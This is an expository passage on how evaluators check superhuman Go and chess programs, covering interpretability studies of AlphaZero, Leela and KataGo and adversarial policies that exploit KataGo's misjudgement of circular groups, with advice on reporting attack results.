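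Programs can also share training data. Leela Zero used some data from ELF OpenGo's networks, according to Wu. In chess, Stockfish's developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions for Stockfish 19, released in 2026. Stockfish still searches very differently, so it can correct Leela's mistakes. But if Leela consistently overrates a type of position, Stockfish's network has learned from those inflated scores. Several Go programs misjudge large circular groups in the same way, so checking one against another would not have exposed the error.

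Checking the estimates with a later version of the same program has similar problems. The later version is usually stronger and may have trained on positions that the old one misplayed, so its disagreements are useful. But if a particular refutation has never come up for either version, their agreement is almost no evidence that the estimate is right. As with ratings, an unrelated program can be a better check even if it is much weaker overall.

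The same difficulty affects attempts to rate players by the quality of their moves. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan is known for doing this in chess. He uses an engine to estimate how much each move loses and a formula to convert the losses into a rating. This gives dozens of measurements per game instead of one result. But the method requires an engine clearly stronger than the player, and no such engine exists for the strongest program.

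Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, ran into this limit. He added up the expected points that players lost through their moves, where a loss of 1 is equivalent to losing a game. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points a game and William Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3. But the best version of Stockfish in the engine games had an average loss of −0.29. This means its moves improved its position according to the engines used to evaluate them, which is impossible if the evaluations are correct. Ismail takes the negative figure to mean that the top engines were stronger than the engines evaluating them. We still don't know how many mistakes the top engines made.

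Average move quality can mislead even when a stronger judge scores the moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measure a move's effect as the change in KataGo's score estimate, in points, and warn that the averages depend on the type of game as well as the player's skill. A quiet game with obvious moves makes both players look accurate. An evaluator comparing two programs this way should give them the same positions.

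### Working back from the end of a game

Estimates near the end of a game are usually the most reliable, because little remains uncertain. An evaluator can use them to look for an earlier move where the estimate should have fallen but didn't. In AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol, the estimate did not clearly fall until eight moves after the apparent mistake.

The method starts from a late position where the result is clear and moves back one turn at a time. At each step, the evaluator runs a large search that includes the moves actually played, so the search can use what happened later. Eventually the evaluator reaches a position where the side that lost still seems to have been winning. That side's next move is the suspected blunder. To test this, the evaluator replaces the move with the best alternative and has strong programs play both versions to the end many times. The number of moves between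 the blunder and the fall in the program's original estimate shows how long the estimate took to reflect the blunder.

An evaluator who finds the first visible drop in the estimated score may still need to check earlier moves. In the KataGo thread, the user spook suggested working back to check a drop at move 257, but Spight noticed that the score had already started to fall at move 248, when White cut off some black stones.

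Evaluators can use a later program to review old games in hindsight. Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo, with 500 visits a position, to review AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo gained the most from move 50, which Lee played, and not from the celebrated move 37. This suggests that Lee's mistake affected the result more than move 37 did, although that depends on KataGo evaluating both moves correctly.

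Self-play can reveal errors in the value estimates of a program that no opponent can beat, because one side loses every game that isn't drawn. The evaluator can collect the games in which the loser's estimate stayed high for longest before collapsing, and check whether the same kind of group (in Go) or pawn structure (in chess) keeps appearing. This method finds only errors that the program's later estimates correct.

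## Looking inside the network

Some errors never show up in a program's estimates, because nothing later in its games corrects them. An evaluator who has a copy of the network can also study what happens between its input and its output. The network processes a position in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called *activations*, from those of the layer before. Only the last layers turn these into move probabilities and a value estimate. The activations might contain information that the network computes but does not use in choosing a move, or show where a known misjudgement begins.

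### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a network that had learned chess without seeing a human game. The network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took broad concepts such as king safety, mobility and threats from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function, and wrote 116 narrower ones themselves.

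Their method is called *probing*. The researchers recorded the activations z of one layer for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then looked for weights w and a constant b that brought

w · z + b

as close as possible to the value of the concept. They tested this formula, the probe, on new positions and scored it with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They did this for every layer and for many stages of a training run of one million steps.

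The probe has to be simple because the board contains all the information needed to work out any of these concepts, and a powerful enough probe could calculate them without using anything the network had computed. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalised large weights, which forced the probe to rely on few activations. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

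Many concepts became much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, a probe of the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75. The opponent's threats of immediate checkmate became easier to detect in later layers, so the network seems to compute some consequences of the opponent's moves before any search begins.

A low score is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. In well-trained AlphaZero networks, the score for threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. The probes also did badly on many pawn concepts, perhaps because this information is spread over many squares and the penalty discourages a probe from using them all.

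McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimates. The number of pieces on each side became important to these predictions between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and king safety, mobility and threats from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought that the version trained for 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces and that the one trained for 32,000 underestimated attacks on the king. This agreement suggests that the analysis captured something real about the network's play. But Kramnik found the weaknesses from the games alone. He could see which attacks worked because a stronger version played them, whereas an evaluator of the strongest program has no stronger opponent to study.

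The researchers also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account. The disagreement therefore reflected a difference in design, not an error by either program.

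### Information that a network does not use

A concept that a probe can read may not affect the program's play. Suppose a probe can read the number of liberties of a Go group from KataGo's activations. The network may use this number to choose moves near the group but not to estimate who will win. The probe may also be reading something correlated with the number of liberties, such as the number of enemy stones nearby. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two will usually be correlated there too.

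*Decodable but Not Faithful* gives an extreme example from small language models trained to explain computer code. A simple classifier could read the correct label for the code from the model's activations 98.6% of the time, but the model's explanations described unrelated algorithms.

To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. This gives stronger evidence than a probe does, but the altered activations may form a combination that no real position produces. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

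### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used such interventions to test whether Leela's policy network considers future moves when it runs without search. They studied a 15-layer transformer version that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could change the activations for one square at a time.

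In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook is not there yet.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's policy network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would not explain the difference. They then used a method called *activation patching*, in which they ran Leela's network on both positions, copied the activations for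 one square in one layer from the altered position into the original, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched the other squares, except the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered. The most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

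Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which pass information between squares. In one head in layer 12, a single number controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect. A probe could also predict with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

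Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece there, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions. An evaluator could use this finding to choose puzzles with longer solutions, although testing the network on puzzles of increasing length would reveal a limit on its look-ahead without studying its activations.

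Because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, their study explains the network's successes. The next one looked at its failures.

### Correct moves that the last layer discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network with a method called the *logit lens*. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the part of the network that chooses moves, skipping the later layers. This gives a preferred move after each layer.

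In some puzzles, a middle layer preferred the correct move but the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*, and some were checkmates in two. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6% without search. The published figures imply that about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 57% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 26% of solved ones.

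The researchers then used Jenner and colleagues' selection rules to collect 8,648 forgotten puzzles and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The signs of look-ahead persisted but were somewhat weaker. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network had apparently computed at least part of the solution before choosing a different move, which in 68% of cases was a quiet move.

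To find out why, they measured which chess concepts each layer's preferred moves tend to improve. If c(s) is the value of a concept in position s, and s_m is the position after move m, a layer's preference for the concept is

Σ π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. Late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce its concern about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

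Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe moves overrides the solutions. The experiment supports this, but puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive should help even where it has not discarded a solution. On the general set, the modified network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. The published percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 had not been solved at any layer, so nearly half of the gain did not come from recovering discarded solutions.

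The last layer also improves play in general. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the version that stopped one layer earlier. With that gap, the weaker version's expected score is only 3%. When an earlier layer prefers a different move, the final choice is usually better.

This is a real bias in the network, but search corrects much of it. With the search settings used to generate Leela's training data, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The full engine also finds the correct moves with enough search, though the last layer's bias slows it down. The bias could therefore make Leela lose games when it searches very little, but the puzzle results aren't evidence that this happens in a normal tournament.

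An evaluator could have found the same bias without studying the layers, because an ordinary puzzle test reveals the missed sacrifices. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing the policy with the value after each legal move would have flagged nearly all of them. The study of the layers added the explanation that the network often computes the solution but fails to use it.

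### Concepts that people lack

Probing works only for concepts that someone can define in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations without starting from a predefined list (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

For each candidate concept, the researchers compared positions along a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with positions along a line it rejected. They then looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations that was higher along the preferred line. The weights define the concept, which has no name at this stage and may mean nothing to a person.

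Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept was prominent, and kept the concept only if it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The second tested for novelty by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than activations from human games. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

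The researchers then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters. The players solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and then solved new positions. All four improved. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16.

That is encouraging evidence that strong players can learn something from the selected positions, but four people are too few to estimate how much a typical grandmaster would gain. The players may also have become better at guessing the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, without grasping a particular concept. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero moves would help distinguish between these explanations.

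A further problem for an evaluator is that the researchers treated AlphaZero's own choices as the correct answers and used its search to decide which lines were good when they looked for concepts. If AlphaZero consistently misjudged a kind of position, the researchers could extract that misjudgement as a new concept and teach it to people. The method may still be useful for understanding strange moves such as AlphaGo's move 37, which an evaluator might otherwise mistake for errors.

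### Circular groups in KataGo

The best-known failure of Go networks is that they misjudge large groups that form a closed ring. Wang and colleagues, who had found this weakness by using a trained opponent, looked for its cause in KataGo's activations.

The researchers began with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one position a group formed a complete ring, and in the other they had broken the ring by moving or recolouring one or two stones. These changes left the best moves and every group's liberties and safety the same, and shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two positions very differently. This comparison needs no access to the activations, and it is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

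They then compared nine versions of the network on a ring position, without search. The last two had trained on some ring positions and judged some of them better. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11, where the newest began to differ from the others. The difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. The error therefore seems to arise in the later layers, after the network has processed the basic features of the board.

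In layer 26, two of the 256 channels stood out. A channel is a set of activations, one for each point on the board. These two differed across the whole board between an older version of the network and the newest. Within the older version, they also differed between a position with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions.

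Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root cause, because the versions already differ in earlier layers. They suggest changing the channels' activity as a next step. The evidence is only a correlation until someone does that and shows that KataGo then judges the group correctly. The correlation narrows down where to look but doesn't explain what the network calculates wrongly.

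David Wu has proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points. The network may count liberties by adding up partial totals as they travel along a group. This gives the right answer on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the totals can keep going round and include the same liberties again, which would make the group look much safer than it is. Large rings are so rare in self-play that training would hardly ever correct the mistake.

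This explanation fits the behaviour well but seems incomplete. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of convolutional layers was also vulnerable to the attack. Convolutional layers are therefore not necessary for the weakness, though Wu could still be right about how it arises in KataGo.

To test Wu's explanation directly, a researcher could start with a probe that reads liberty counts accurately for ordinary groups. If Wu is right, the same probe should overcount the liberties of rings and become accurate again when a stone breaks the ring. The researcher could then lower the count in the activations and check whether KataGo starts to defend the group. No published study seems to have run this full test.

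### Finding a weakness from the inside

None of these methods appears to have been the first to expose a weakness that makes a strong program lose games. A trained opponent exposed the weakness with circular groups, and the study of activations came later. The forgotten puzzles are closer to an exception, because the researchers found a new pattern by examining the layers, but the bias largely disappears when the program uses search.

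In at least one small case, researchers predicted a network's error by examining its weights. Leela Zero's network uses the top edge of the board to store information about the value of passing. The researchers predicted that attractive moves on a particular row would wrongly make passing look better. They built an artificial position and rotated it, which should make no difference in Go. In one orientation, the network gave passing two to three times the probability it did in the others. These outputs contradicted each other, but the network's preferences among the other moves hardly changed.

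Such discoveries are rare partly because an evaluator usually has to suspect a particular weakness before starting. There are countless concepts to probe for, and nobody would have chosen "closed ring of stones" without a reason. Comparing two versions of a network is more open-ended. The evaluator can run both on a large set of positions and pick out those where their activations differ most, even if their estimates agree. These positions won't all contain errors, but they are a reasonable place to start testing.

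Studying the activations is more useful once a failure is known. If a probe can read the correct liberty count but the value estimate is still wrong, the network represents the count but doesn't use it properly. If the count is wrong, the problem is earlier in the computation. The evaluator can then build positions that isolate the faulty step and check with a normal search whether the program still plays the wrong move.

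## Training an opponent to find a losing line

Wang and colleagues did not know that KataGo misjudged circular groups when they trained a second program to beat it. The second program found the weakness by trial and error. A program trained to beat one particular opponent, rather than to play well in general, is called an *adversarial policy*, or adversary, and its opponent is called the *victim*. An evaluator can use this method without suspecting any particular weakness. A win by the adversary is also stronger evidence than a misjudged position, because the adversary has to reach the position itself, with legal moves from the start of a game.

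The project began with a constructed position. In the published example, Black wins simply by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, it lost with Black 40% of the time. But the position looks nothing like one from a real game, so the result didn't show whether an opponent could make KataGo lose one.

### Why a weak player can win

A strong Go player needs an answer to every good move an opponent could make, while an adversary needs answers only to the moves its victim plays. Suppose each side has ten plausible moves at every turn, so that the next ten moves can go in 10 billion ways. If the victim always plays the same move in the same position, only the adversary's five moves vary, which leaves 100,000 possible sequences.

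Timbers and colleagues explain that once the opponent's strategy is fixed, it is part of the environment, like the rules of the game. The adversary then faces a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) can handle. The optimal solution to that problem is a best response to the opponent. The adversary may play moves that any amateur would punish, as long as this opponent doesn't.

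A best response would do at least as well as the adversary, so the adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If it wins a share w of its games, playing each colour half the time, the bound (with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1) is

2w − 1.

A share of 72% gives a bound of 0.44. The bound holds regardless of how the researchers found the strategy or how badly it does against other opponents. A share below 50% gives no useful bound, but if the adversary wins even one game with each colour, the victim must have blundered in at least one of those games.

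### How Wang and colleagues trained the adversary

The researchers kept the victim, KataGo's network, fixed while the adversary learned, just as a published version stays fixed after someone downloads it. They limited themselves to *gray-box access*, meaning they could give the network any position and read its outputs but could not look at its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

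The training followed KataGo's own method with a few changes. The adversary played against the victim instead of against itself, and it learned only from positions where it was to move, since imitating the victim's moves would have taught it to play like the victim. Its network started with random weights and was small enough that one evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation of the strongest victim's network.

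Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's moves, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's victim is a different program, so the researchers had the search choose the adversary's moves in the usual way but sample the victim's replies from KataGo's policy network.

Suppose a trap wins if KataGo falls into it and loses otherwise, and KataGo's network gives the correct reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search would eventually focus on the correct reply and value the trap at about −1. The adversary's search weights the replies by the network's probabilities, so it values the trap at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Joshi's search for odds games values traps highly in a similar way, but it has to guess what mistakes the opponent will make, while the adversary can query the actual opponent.

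This model is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's replies when KataGo searches. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns inside the adversary's search. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so 600 visits by the adversary against a victim with 4,096 would require about 2.5 million visits. Simulating KataGo with fewer visits takes much less computation and still helps. In five games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary made a mistake in a winning position and lost. Simulating KataGo with only 100 visits corrected three of the five mistakes.

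A network with random weights loses every game to a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn which moves are better. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, let the adversary learn something even from defeats. The adversary also trained against increasingly strong victims. For the main attack, it started against an early KataGo network and moved through ten later ones, all without search. It then played the strongest network with search, at roughly double the visits in each stage, up to 131,072. It advanced when it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

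### The early pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory. When it then passed, KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. But the researchers used a standard set of computer rules, under which an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so KataGo got no points for the empty regions that the scattered stones touched.

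KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move in these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since the attack works only under computer scoring. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) replies that KataGo has no built-in representation of how people score games, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. The pass was also a blunder under the rules KataGo was playing by. It had trained on those rules more than on any others, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play.

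This attack was still the lesser finding, because it stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits, and almost everyone who uses KataGo gives it more than that. A hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing while it had moves left outside its secure territory also defeated the attack, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games.

### The circular group

Wang and colleagues added that rule to KataGo and trained a new adversary, which learned to capture a large group that forms a ring.

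In a typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

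In most such games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
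| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo passes the best human players at about 128 visits. They reached this figure by adding up rating gaps across several programs. This method assumes that strength is transitive, and the adversary is a counterexample. But the margin is large at 512 visits, where the same estimate puts KataGo more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player.

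The result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 57% to 84%. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers also ran 1,024 parts of KataGo's search in parallel, which weakens it for a given number of visits. Neither problem changes the conclusion much, because even the bottom of the interval is above half, and 10 million visits would take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

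Training this adversary took about 2,220 processor days. Training KataGo took at least 15,880, so the adversary used no more than 14% as much processor time. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's processor time, won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits and the passing rule.

More search helped KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to a less trained adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

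The adversary had adapted to the deeper searches it faced in training. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the less trained adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to save it. The fully trained adversary, playing against 10 million visits, averaged 8.4 moves. The longer the delay, the deeper KataGo must search to see the capture. Because of its bias about rings, KataGo needs a certain amount of search to judge each position correctly, and an adversary can choose positions that require more search than KataGo can do.

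### A novice and an expert

Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, beat the adversaries himself, which showed that they had not defeated KataGo by being better Go players. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat the ring-capturing adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing one by more than 250 points in each of two games. The stronger adversary then played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

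These games were not quite a fair test, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of those opponents would have helped the adversary much, because its methods often failed even against other versions of KataGo. A strong general player would have beaten novices even while predicting their moves with the wrong network.

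Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to beat the program the same way without a computer's help. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the method. The player makes a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live, and lets the program surround it. He then loosely surrounds the program's surrounding stones and starts to fill their liberties. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending them.

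Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the other game, he captured the ring but was too far behind to win. He even beat this program after giving it nine handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo, by comparison, received a two-stone handicap and lost one game in three.

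These wins show that the weakness is general, not a single losing sequence that an attacker can replay. Pelrine had to create the ring from different openings, against programs whose moves he couldn't predict exactly.

### Why the attack only partly transferred

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, replying to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would belong among the top 250. The adversary loses to novices, so it could hardly have won this often by ordinary play, and its wins came from capturing rings of stones.

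David Wu, KataGo's creator, ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions and found that all of them badly misjudged rings. He thinks the adversary's win rates were low despite this shared weakness mainly because it had trained only against KataGo. Programs also prefer different moves when several seem equally good, and some of those moves happen to interfere with the attack.

An adversary isn't trained to counter defences that its victim never plays. Wang and colleagues saw this effect between versions of KataGo too. As the passing adversary trained against the newest network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary's search also used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

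Pelrine's results suggest that the attack transfers better when a person plays it. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. But the adversary had faced Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Wu attributes the shared misjudgement to counting a ring's liberties twice. The essay argues that this can't fully explain it, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside it. Wu replies that this supports his view. He notes that in many positions, breaking the ring removes the error even if the inner group stays surrounded, and that the error doesn't depend on whether the liberties are inside or outside.

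Wu also explains why self-play didn't correct the error. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, appear in almost every game, and a few layers of the network can cover the whole shape. Large rings that aren't already safe probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. A method of counting that fails only on those would be right almost all the time, and a correct one would use more of the network's capacity. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea.

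### Earlier and parallel attacks

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind developed a similar method and applied it to Go, poker and several other games. They also kept the opponent fixed and used its strategy inside the search. In games with hidden information, their search calculates how likely each possible hand is, given what the opponent has done, and samples hands according to those probabilities.

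In Go, the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero had 800 visits. The second figure gives a lower bound of 0.3 on exploitability. The strength of AlphaZero at 800 visits is less certain. Wang and colleagues compared it with other programs in several ways, and their estimates ranged from the level of the top 300 players in the world to slightly better than any human.

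Timbers and colleagues also tested the attacker itself, first running it against players whose exploitability they knew or could safely assume. In all 12 games and variants they tried, it achieved at least 90% of what an exact best response would win against opponents that chose moves at random. This kind of check helps evaluators judge how much weight to give a later failure by the attacker to beat a program.

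Lisý and Bowling's poker attacker, which looks only one action ahead, is much simpler and needs less computation, but it is sensitive to its settings. One test opponent always calls. The best response is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything if the attacker is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand. The simple attacker bets everything as soon as it is ahead, and earned only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it earned 49.

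The same change had a much larger effect against a real competitor. With 56 bet sizes in every round, the attacker won 619 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the University of Alberta's 2013 program. When it waited for the last two rounds, it won 5,062 thousandths per hand, so the first result had understated the program's exploitability by a factor of at least eight.

DeepMind had already used opponents of this kind to train a program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that plain self-play can cycle without progress, because a program may forget how to beat its earlier versions. DeepMind therefore trained a league of players. The main players tried to beat everyone, while *exploiters* tried only to expose the main players' flaws. The final program ranked above 99.8% of active players, although Grzegorz Komincz,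 a professional, said he could still spot some weaknesses.

An exploiter's victim keeps learning, unlike the victim of Wang and colleagues' adversary. A main player may fix a flaw soon after an exploiter finds it, so the exploiters' wins during training don't measure how exploitable the finished program is. To measure that, an evaluator would have to freeze the program and train a new opponent against it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters find weaknesses much better when they train towards specific goals. An evaluator could try the same with a Go adversary, for instance by rewarding it for capturing a large group as well as for winning.

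### Is such a program still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes one side of a dispute that followed the attack. It argues that strong amateurs can beat the strongest programs under normal rules, and that the score is what matters, even though a computer discovered the method. Chess players prepare with computers too, and someone who used one to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then won would still have beaten Carlsen. Pelrine also had to understand a strategy and apply it in new positions, which is what playing Go consists of.

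One reader replied that the people in these games were carrying out a plan found by a program, which was trained using up to 14% as much compute as KataGo. If someone could train a program by querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable who was beating him. Gleave and colleagues still use the word "superhuman" but treat robustness as separate, because they think a program can be better than top professionals in most games and worse than an amateur in certain positions.

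Both sides accept the results but disagree about which opponents should count. In 2022, KataGo was superhuman in ordinary even games against people who didn't know about its weakness with circular groups, but the same version was not superhuman against people who had learned to exploit it. Calling it superhuman is therefore reasonable if we specify whom it has played and what they knew. The word is also still useful for describing normal play. In 2026, the world's top-ranked player still thought an even game against KataGo was hopeless, though by then its developers had trained it on circular groups.

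The dispute matters less to an evaluator than it seems. Once someone repeatedly beats a program, the claim that no person can beat it is false, but the program can still play better than professionals in most positions. Its strength in most positions is what matters to someone who uses it to analyse ordinary games.

### When no attack succeeds

Failing to train an adversary that beats the program does not establish an upper bound on the program's exploitability. Even if the adversary loses every game, a best response might win every game. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to show that every possible strategy fails, which nobody can do for Go on a full-size board.

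Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, but none worked well against KataGo with the passing rule. At 220 million training steps, their trained adversary won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. By 545 million steps, it won 95.7% of games. If they had stopped training at 400 million, they might have wrongly concluded that search was a sufficient defence.

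The schedule of victims could also mislead. As the adversary got better at beating the strongest network, it got worse against the earliest one. The researchers think the weaker network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones. They don't think it was any better at detecting the traps. A program can therefore survive an attack without detecting it, and a slightly different attack may succeed.

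A report of a failed attack is useful only if readers can judge how hard the evaluator tried. The evaluator should report how much computation the attack used, preferably as a share of the computation used to train the program, and whether the attacker was still improving at the end. The report should also describe the attacker's access to the program. An evaluator who could see only the program's moves has tested less than one who could query its network, and one with the weights could try still more, such as starting the attacker's training from a copy of the program.

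The variety of attacks matters as much as the compute they use. Ten runs of one method may all miss the same weakness, so the evaluator should vary the starting network, the schedule of victims and the way the search predicts replies, and report the runs that failed. The report should also list the victim's settings, including its version, its visits and the rules, because a program that withstands an attack at 4,096 visits may lose to it at 100.

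When an attack succeeds, the evaluator should report the adversary's win rate with each colour and the number of games, and show that the adversary loses to an ordinary player whom the victim beats. Without such a loss, the adversary may just be a stronger program than the victim. Wang and colleagues reported training compute and the amount of search alongside win rates for the same reason, since anyone could beat KataGo by training a better version of it for longer.

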